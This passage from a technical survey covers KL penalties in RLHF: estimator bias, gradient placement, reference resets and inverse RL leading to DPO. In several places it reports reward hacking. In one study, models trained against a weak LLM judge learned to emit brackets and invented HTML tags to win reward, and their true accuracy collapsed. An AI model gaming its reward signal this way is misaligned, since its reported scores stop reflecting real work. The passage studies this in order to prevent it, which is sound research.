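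The guarantees of Zhan and colleagues require evaluating each policy accurately before improving it. Three results from 2026 concern agents that must learn the transition probabilities from samples. The table gives, up to logarithmic factors, the number of transitions needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal regularised value, where $K$ is the number of state–action pairs.

| Result | Source of transitions | Regulariser | Transitions |
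|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Lan | Simulator | Convex | $K/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ |
| Jia and Lan | Simulator | Strongly convex | $K/\big((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon\big)$ |
| *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent* | One continuous run | Strongly convex | $1/\big((1-\gamma)^5\sigma\varepsilon\big)$ |
| Liu | Simulator | KL to a fixed reference | $K/\big((1-\gamma)^3\beta\varepsilon\big)$ for $\varepsilon<\beta$ |

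Jia and Lan (2026), in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, add a mirror-descent step to value iteration, so the algorithm never has to evaluate a policy in full. They also address a weakness of value iteration, which is that a policy with nearly optimal value can give almost no probability to some optimal actions, making it a poor starting point for further training. When the transitions are known, their algorithm resets the policy to uniform at regular intervals but keeps the value estimates. This bounds the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the learned one by $2\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

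*Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent* gives an algorithm that needs no simulator and learns from one long run of a separate behaviour policy. After every policy step, it makes one temporal-difference update, which moves the stored action values towards the observed reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. If the transitions are known and every action value gets a full update, the error, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run, shrinks by a factor of $\max\{\gamma,\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)\}$. For $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=9$, this factor is 0.9, compared with 0.99 for Zhan and colleagues, even though each evaluation is now a single step.

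The sampled version has stricter requirements. The behaviour policy must try every action in every state and be able to reach every state from every other without falling into a fixed cycle. The quantity $\sigma$ in the table is the long-run frequency of the rarest state–action pair, so one rarely tried pair can dominate the bound. The theorem also requires very small steps. An experiment with 50 states and 10 actions used $\beta=0.7$ and a $\lambda$ of 2.5 million, settings that are unlikely to be used in practice, and each run took 500 million transitions. The error fell quickly at first and then more slowly, in line with the theorem.

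Liu analyses a more direct method, which estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then solves the resulting regularised MDP exactly. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, Liu's bound is 100 times smaller than the best earlier one. For small enough $\varepsilon$, Liu proves that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even if it chooses where to sample.

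The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ comes from states that the agent visits repeatedly, because an error in one transition probability then affects the value at every visit. When Liu replaced the loops in a small test problem with chains of new states, the exponent fell from about 3 to about 2.

This difficulty is mostly absent when a language model writes a single response, because the transitions are already known. In RLHF, these algorithms take the learned reward $\hat r$ as given. A faster algorithm reaches the optimum for $\hat r$ sooner, but some of the reward at that optimum may come from errors in $\hat r$.

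## How the penalty is applied when training language models

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over every response the policy could generate. This average cannot feasibly be computed exactly for a language model, so training code estimates it from responses the policy has just generated. The common estimation methods do not all optimise the same objective, and some can push the policy away from the reference.

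### One training step

A step starts when the policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward model scores the finished response, and the program looks up the probability of each token under the policy and under the reference. It then gives token $t$ the reward

$$r_t=\hat r(x,y)\,\mathbf 1[t=T]-\beta\,\ell_t,$$

where $\mathbf 1[t=T]$ is 1 for the last token and 0 for the others. The log ratio $\ell_t=\ln(p_t/q_t)$ compares the token's probability under the policy, $p_t$, with its probability under the reference, $q_t$. Suppose that a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 under the reference. The log ratios are 0.223, 0 and 0.405. With $\beta=0.1$ and a score of 1.2, the token rewards are −0.022, 0 and 1.159, which add up to 1.137.

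For each token, the program then sums the rewards from that token to the end of the response and subtracts a baseline, such as the average total for other responses to the same prompt. With a baseline of 1, the results are 0.137, 0.159 and 0.159. The update moves the parameters along the gradient of each token's log probability, weighted by these numbers. All three numbers are positive, so the tokens become more likely.

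The log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the whole response (see the first section), so the total penalty averages to $\beta$ times the response-level KL divergence. But the total for a single response is negative when that response is less likely under the policy than under the reference.

Ziegler and colleagues did not fix $\beta$ in advance. They chose a target divergence $\kappa$ and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each batch. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of an online course, gives the rule:

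$$e=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\kappa}{\kappa},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

If the divergence stays well above the target, the controller raises $\beta$ by 2% per update, which doubles it in 35 updates. Runs with different random seeds end at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. The target is a divergence budget like those described earlier, so doubling every learned reward would not change the policy the controller is meant to reach. Developers have since mostly gone back to a small fixed $\beta$. The TRL library no longer includes its version of the controller, and the open-instruct codebase uses a constant 0.05.

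### Three estimates from one sample

Write $\ell=\ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ for the log ratio of a sample $y$ drawn from $\pi$, which may be a token or a whole response. Training code uses three estimates of the KL divergence, which Schulman described in a 2020 note:

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\,\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition. The average of $k_3$ is also the KL divergence, because $e^{-\ell}$ is the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, whose average under $\pi$ is one. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative. The average of $k_2$ is not exactly the KL divergence, but it is close when the two policies are close.

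$k_3$ is appealing because it is less noisy than $k_1$ when the policy is close to the reference. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.020. A single sample of $k_1$ then has a standard deviation of 0.199, about ten times the divergence, while a single sample of $k_3$ has a standard deviation of 0.005. The advantage disappears further from the reference. If the policy gives the responses 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.368 and the standard deviations are 0.66 for $k_1$ and 0.67 for $k_3$.

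### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training requires the gradient of the divergence with respect to the policy's parameters. Adding an unbiased estimate of the divergence to the loss and differentiating it automatically usually gives the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They found this mistake in open-source libraries and in the published pseudocode of GRPO.

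The parameters affect the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways. They change the value of $k$ for each sample, and they change which samples the policy draws. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)].$$

Automatic differentiation of a loss gives only the first term, because the software treats the samples as fixed. Adding the estimate to the reward, as in the training step above, gives only the second. For $k_1$, the first term is

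$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\ln\pi(y)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0,$$

so the correct gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big].$$

Subtracting $\beta k_1$ from the reward therefore gives exactly the intended penalty. Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but no penalty. The table shows the results for each estimate under the 0.9/0.1 policy, where the true divergence is 0.368 and the true gradient is 0.198. The gradient is with respect to the log-odds of the first response, and a positive value pulls the policy back towards the reference.

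| Estimate | Average value | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| $k_3$ | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

The negative entries arise because the estimates are never negative. The second response has become rarer than it was under the reference, and the policy should make it more likely again. But its $k_3$ is 2.39, compared with 0.14 for the first response. Subtracting $k_3$ therefore lowers the second response's reward more, and training makes that response even rarer.

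Putting $k_2$ in the loss gives the right gradient, although its average value is wrong. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on a similar fact. If $A$ is the estimated advantage of a response, held constant, then minimising $(\beta\ell-A)^2/(2\beta)$ on fresh samples follows the gradient of the whole regularised objective. When $A=0$, this loss is $\beta k_2$.

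Putting $k_3$ in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. Close to the reference the two directions hardly differ: for the 0.6/0.4 policy the gradients are 0.100 and 0.097. Further away they lead to different optimal policies. Tang and Munos give the optimum for the opposite direction as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c-\hat r(y)},$$

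with the constant $c$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example with three responses, where the reward model badly overrates the rarest one, this makes a large difference. At $\beta=2$ the intended penalty leaves that response at 3.7% and gives a true reward of 0.318. The opposite penalty raises it to 27%, with a true reward of −0.25.

The correct gradient weights $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$ by $\ell$, which keeps growing as a response becomes more likely than it was under the reference. The $k_3$ loss weights it by $1-e^{-\ell}$, which never exceeds 1. A response that the policy has made 100 times more likely gets a weight of 4.6 under the correct gradient and 0.99 under the $k_3$ loss. The $k_3$ loss is therefore much weaker against the rare, overrated responses that the penalty is meant to hold back. This calculation treats the response as one action, and the size of the effect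 over many tokens is an empirical question.

Tang and Munos confirmed these predictions in small problems where they could compute the exact answer. With $k_1$ in the loss, the divergence drifted upwards. With $k_3$ in the loss and a reward to maximise, training converged to the optimum for the divergence taken in the opposite direction. They also report that, for language models, the choice matters most when the divergence is large.

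*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) corrects the gradient of $k_3$ by multiplying $k_3$ by the ratio of the sample's probability to a frozen copy of that probability. The ratio equals one, so the estimate does not change, but the ratio's gradient is $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, which supplies the missing term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. If the samples come from an older copy of the policy, even $k_2$ gives a biased gradient, and the program has to weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one.

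### In the reward or in the loss

With several tokens there is a further difference. The gradient of the response-level divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\ell_s$ is the log ratio of token $s$. Each token answers for its own log ratio and for all later ones. Earlier log ratios drop out because $\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ averages to zero given the text before it. A penalty in the loss, even with the correct gradient at each token, keeps only $\ell_t$ and ignores the later terms.

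Suppose the first word of a reply determines its language, and the policy and the reference each choose English half the time and French half the time. After that word, the policy matches the reference in English but diverges from it by 20 nats in French. The token-level gradient corrects only the French text after the first word, while the full gradient also makes the French first word less likely.

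*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of applying the penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable, best scores |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Stable, lower scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |

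This is close to what the gradients predict. At $\beta=0.05$, using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss raised Qwen's scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. Llama's relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences, so it's hard to conclude that the correct gradient helps mainly with unfamiliar tasks.

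Some of the gap between the two stable arrangements may come from a difference in penalty strength, because both scored better with a smaller $\beta$ and the same $\beta$ does not restrain the policy equally in each. The reward was also a program that checked the final answer, so the experiment measures how well the models learned mathematics and does not show which arrangement protects better against a faulty $\hat r$.

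Shah and colleagues found the same ranking when the samples came from an older copy of the policy, as they do in large runs that generate text and update parameters in parallel. Training without a penalty was unstable in some of these runs, and either of the two stable arrangements prevented the instability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends putting the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt a corrected $k_3$. It bases this advice on the studies above, so it is not separate evidence.

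Zhang and Ba reach the opposite conclusion for reasoning models. They argue that when a model writes thousands of tokens before answering, penalising each token for every later departure does not help, and that the penalty should instead be applied to each token separately in the loss. They trained a 3B model to answer questions with a search engine. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2% over seven test sets, while WARP, an existing method with a response-level penalty, averaged 10.6%. Because this compares two whole methods, it does not isolate the effect of where the penalty is applied.

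Response length may explain part of the disagreement. The sum of later log ratios gets noisier as responses get longer, so the correct gradient may be a good choice for short responses but too noisy for long ones. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, and none of these papers varied length while holding everything else constant.

Zhang and Ba also reduce the noise directly. At each position they compute the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one extra sample. When they used the divergence from the reference to the policy, combining this method with a moving reference, described below, raised the average on the search tasks from 34.8% to 42.3%. With the usual direction, the average reached only 36.4%, or 42.5% with an extra term that encourages varied output.

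### Clipping the log ratio

A few responses can have extreme log ratios that dominate a batch, so some programs clip $\ell$ to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound on the sampling error that, for rewards between 0 and 1, is proportional to $1+2\beta\tau$. At $\beta=0.1$, cutting $\tau$ from 50 to 5 reduces this factor from 11 to 2. But clipping also changes the objective slightly, and more data does not remove that difference.

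The difference matters most for responses far from the reference. Once a response's log ratio exceeds $\tau$, making the response more likely doesn't increase its penalty per sample. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, a policy that always gives the overrated response has a log ratio of 4.61 and a regularised score of $3-4.61=-1.61$. With $\tau=1$ the score becomes $3-1=2$, and no policy does better. A threshold that low is unrealistic for whole responses, but at any threshold, always giving the overrated response becomes optimal if its learned reward is high enough.

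### Resetting the reference

Developers can also change the penalty's reference policy. The simplest way is to train for a while, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. If every round reaches its exact optimum, this is the moving reference described in the previous section, so $k$ rounds produce the same policy as a single run with the penalty weakened from $\beta$ to $\beta/k$, but take longer.

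Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that they do better than that. The researchers trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. It relabelled the comparisons used to fit $\hat r$ and judged the final summaries against reference summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with the reference summaries that each model won.

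| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

In experiments with Pythia 1B, none of a range of $\beta$ values with a fixed reference matched the true reward achieved with resets. The equivalence with $\beta/k$ therefore does not fully describe real training, in which the policy does not move from one exact optimum to the next.

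They explain this by the shape of the learned reward. Early in each round, the learned reward rises quickly and the gradient is large. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the policy settles where small changes in its parameters barely affect its score. Over the same period, $\hat r$ becomes more accurate on the policy's own summaries, so the next round starts with a better training signal. They connect these two changes by proving that if the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, then a sharp peak in $\hat r$ must be an error, and a policy that avoids sharp peaks avoids those errors.

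The theorem applies to continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and it requires a measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. It also does not cover errors spread over a wide, flat region. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers in general, avoiding sharp peaks may not help.

A more direct test supports the explanation. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. With this penalty, the 3B model won 59.2% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, against 52.8% with a KL penalty to a fixed reference and 44.2% with no regulariser. Resets did less well, winning 49.2% at this size and beating the fixed reference for only one of three model sizes. Their large gains on summaries may therefore not carry over to other tasks, or to a fixed amount of compute, since resets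 also need many more gradient steps.

### Moving averages and penalties to two policies

Instead of occasional resets, Zhang and Ba move the reference a little at a time. Its parameters are a running average of the policy's parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

The recommended setting is $\eta=0.99$, with the reference updated once every ten training steps. If the policy stopped changing, the reference would take about 690 steps to move halfway to it.

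Their equations show how this differs from a fixed reference. Near the reference, the KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the parameters, with a curvature $F$. Consider one parameter, a steady push from the reward, a learning rate $\alpha$ and an average updated at every step. The gap between policy and reference settles at a constant size, and the policy keeps moving at a fraction

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta F}$$

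of its speed without a penalty. With $\eta=0.99$ and $\alpha\beta F=0.09$, that is a tenth. With a fixed reference, $\eta=1$ and the policy stops. A moving average therefore slows the pursuit of an error in $\hat r$ but does not set a limit to it. If $\alpha\beta F$ exceeds $1+\eta$, training becomes unstable.

On the search tasks, the moving average alone raised GRPO's score from 31.2% to 34.8%. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5B reasoning model averaged 52.8%, compared with 50.3% with ordinary GRPO. Slow drift from the starting policy does the least harm in settings like these two, where answers can be checked.

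Other methods penalise departure from the initial policy and from the previous one at once. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, point out that the two penalties are equivalent to one. In the notation used here,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)=(\beta+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}})+\text{constant},$$

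where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,\pi_k^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$. As the policy improves, so does the mixture.

He and colleagues compared this with standard PPO, which penalises divergence from the initial policy and clips each update relative to the previous one. On a dataset of requests for help, a language model acting as judge preferred the PPO policy to the initial policy 81% of the time. With both penalties the figure was 88%, or 90% if they also kept the clipping. They argue that PPO confines the policy to the overlap between two regions, and that this overlap shrinks during training. This is only partly convincing, because clipping limits the change in each update but not where the policy ends up. With exact updates, the double penalty converges to the optimum for $\beta$ alone, as the previous section explained. He and colleagues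 hold the sum $\beta+\lambda$ constant, so increasing $\lambda$ also weakens the penalty to the initial policy. They do report higher reward at the same divergence, which a weaker penalty alone would not produce if both methods reached their exact optima.

Papers do not always make clear which policy their "KL penalty" measures divergence from. In the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), it is the policy that generated the current batch, because the models start from scratch and have no separate reference. On tasks where the only reward came at the end, GRPO's error rose during training without that penalty. This is evidence that limiting the size of updates matters, but it is not evidence about penalties to a fixed reference.

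### Where developers keep the penalty and where they drop it

A KL penalty to a fixed reference is still the standard choice when training on learned preference rewards. Lambert describes it as the most popular regulariser in RLHF implementations as of 2026, and notes that most alternatives disappear within about a model generation. Reasoning training, where a program checks the answers, has moved away from the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it. Lambert adds GLM-5, whose developers dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement". Accounts of Kimi K2 conflict. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that kept the penalty for stability, while Lambert writes that neither K2 nor K3 used one.

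The argument for dropping the penalty is that a correct checker leaves little for the policy to exploit, so the penalty mostly slows learning. Ackermann and colleagues also cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, discussed later, as evidence that the penalty may not improve performance even with learned rewards. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to keep the model fairly close to the original even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own samples.

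Ackermann and colleagues tested the two situations separately by training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), once with a rule-based checker and once with a small language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer but was easy to fool. The table gives the true accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Checker, 0.5B | Checker, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
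| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regulariser | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the checker, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the 1.5B model. With the judge, the 1.5B model trained without a regulariser almost stopped giving correct answers. Policies trained this way learned to add brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage at 1.5B but helped little at 0.5B. Only the 0.5B figures are averages over several runs, so the exact size of the benefit at 1.5B is uncertain.

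A small penalty can also help keep training stable when answers are checkable. Zhang and Ba found that they needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. Lambert and colleagues saw a similar effect in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they chose $\beta=0$ for the final version.

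Their instabilities appeared in tasks with more than ten turns but not in tasks with fewer than five. Lambert attributes them to drift from the policy that generated the samples, which may be several updates old or run on software that computes slightly different probabilities. Newer recipes deal with this by ignoring tokens to which the current policy and the sampling policy assign probabilities that differ too much. This rule needs no reference policy and, like PPO's clipping, does not limit how far training can eventually move the policy.

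A few methods drop the KL penalty even when the reward is learned. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the reward instead. They assume that the true rewards for a prompt differ from $\hat r$ by at most some total amount. They then train the policy to minimise its worst-case regret, the furthest it could fall short of the best policy for the true rewards. In practice, this adds a bonus to GRPO's reward for high-scoring responses that the policy still rarely gives. With this bonus, the true reward, again represented by a stronger reward model, peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

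Those figures are the highest points of each run, and a developer who cannot observe the true reward would not know when to stop. The method also has no reference policy, so as the allowance for error grows, its exact solution approaches a policy that gives every possible response equal probability. For a language model, nearly all of those responses are gibberish. Wang and colleagues still measure the KL divergence from the initial policy and use it to set the size of the allowance.

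## Recovering a reward from a regularised optimal policy

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an observed policy is optimal and looks for a reward that would make it so. Without regularisation, the policy provides very little information about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that a constant reward makes every action optimal. In the stay-or-leave problem, staying gives a reward of 1 and repeats the decision, while leaving gives 0 and ends it. An observer who sees an agent always stay can infer only that the reward for staying is at least 0.

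A regularised agent's policy gives more information about the reward, because its action probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference, the optimal policy stays with probability 0.981, and a different reward for staying would change this probability.

### Inverting the Bellman equation

Taking logarithms of the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives $\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})=q^*(s,a)-v^*(s)$. The action value $q^*$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

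$$r(s,a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

An observer can estimate $\pi^*$ and $P$ from a long enough record of behaviour, but not $v$. Cao and colleagues prove, for an entropy bonus, that any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for the reward that this formula gives, whatever function of the state we choose for $v$.

The same holds for a KL penalty, and it takes one line to check. With this reward and $v$ as the guess, the action values are $v(s)+\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and their smooth maximum is

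$$\beta\ln\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\beta}\,\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=v(s).$$

So $v$ solves the regularised Bellman equation, and this solution is unique because the Bellman operator is a contraction. Counting degrees of freedom gives the same result. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 entries. The policy supplies 40 independent constraints, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, and the remaining 10 degrees of freedom correspond to the values of the 10 states.

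Two rewards therefore have the same regularised optimal policy exactly when they differ by a term of the form

$$\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Adding such a term is called potential-based shaping. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel except for $\Phi(s_0)$, so every policy gains the same amount from a given starting state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of choice with random rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, where rewards can also differ on events that have probability zero under the optimal policy.

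In the stay-or-leave problem, setting $v=0$ gives a reward of 0.67 for staying and −3.26 for leaving. These rewards produce the same policy as the true rewards of 1 and 0, so the difference does no harm in this environment. If the rules change so that staying also ends the problem, the regularised optimal policy stays 73% of the time under the true rewards but 98% of the time under the shaped rewards.

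### Ways to settle the free values

Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state. Kang's example is a classic model of bus maintenance, in which the cost of replacing an engine is part of the specification. If the known action $a_s$ has reward zero, the inversion formula becomes an equation for $v$ alone:

$$v(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,v(s')-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_s\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_s\mid s)}.$$

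The right-hand side is a contraction, so the solution is unique. In the stay-or-leave problem, leaving is the known action. Its log ratio is $\ln(0.0192/0.5)=-3.26$, so $v=3.26$, and the reward for staying is $0.67+3.26-0.9\times3.26=1$. If the assumed reward for leaving is wrong, the method returns a shaped reward that fits the behaviour just as well, so the mistake cannot be detected from the data.

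*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the policy and then selects a least-squares reward. This gives the estimator a definite target, which may not be the agent's true reward.

Cao and colleagues add data rather than assumptions. Suppose a second agent has the same reward but a different discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ or different transition probabilities $\tilde P$. Setting the two inversion formulas equal gives

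$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}=\tilde v(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s')-v(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Each state–action pair gives one linear equation, and each state has two unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine at least one of the value functions, and hence the reward, up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they fail to do so when some non-trivial shaping in one environment has the same effect on the reward as some shaping in the other. In an extreme case, where actions do not affect the next state, neither agent ever gives up reward now for a better state later, so a second discount factor adds no information about the reward.

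Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. From one policy with $\gamma=0.95$, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true ones. Adding the optimal policy for $\gamma=0.25$ let it recover the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about ten times smaller. They gave the program the exact policies and transition probabilities. If these were estimated instead, small errors could grow when the equations are close to degenerate.

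Restricting the reward can also make it identifiable. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, one policy identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Kang applies this result to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to separate a reward from a shaping term, and concludes that the separation is reliable only under conditions of this kind.

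### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Most practical methods restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form to model how taxi drivers choose routes. Let $f(\zeta)$ list the features of a route $\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and let $\theta$ be the unknown weights. Weights of zero make every route optimal, so optimality alone cannot select $\theta$. Requiring the model to match the drivers' average features does not settle the matter either, since many distributions over routes do so. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which has the form

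$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

When transitions are deterministic, this is the optimal policy for an entropy bonus with $\beta=1$ and no discounting, because the entropy of the route distribution is the expected sum of the entropies at each junction. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the drivers' average features minus the model's. At each training step, the algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the action probabilities, then forwards from the start to calculate how often the model uses each road.

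At the optimum the features match, so the model earns as much true reward on average as the drivers do, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The learned weights need not be the true ones, so imitating behaviour in a fixed environment is easier than finding out what motivates it.

The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Each model predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips from their start and end points.

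| Model | Distance shared with actual route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax of ordinary action values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Same weights, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The lead over the softmax model is small but statistically significant. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the models with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third of the trips. The softmax model, which uses ordinary action values, divides trips evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets half and the others a quarter each. A KL penalty to a reference that chooses uniformly at every junction also gives 50/25/25. If drivers use the routes equally, an observer who assumes that penalty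 with $\beta=1$ will wrongly infer that the separate route's reward is lower than the others' by $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that an agent facing the real transition probabilities produces this distribution only if each action's probability is proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$, as it would be for an agent that ignores the future. The product is also the formula for exact conditioning on success, which, as an earlier section showed, overestimates the chance of favourable transitions.

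### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the inversion to language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the whole response as one action. There is then no next state, and the value of the prompt is $\beta\ln Z(x)$:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

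$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

The reward has disappeared. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the labellers' choices gives the DPO loss,

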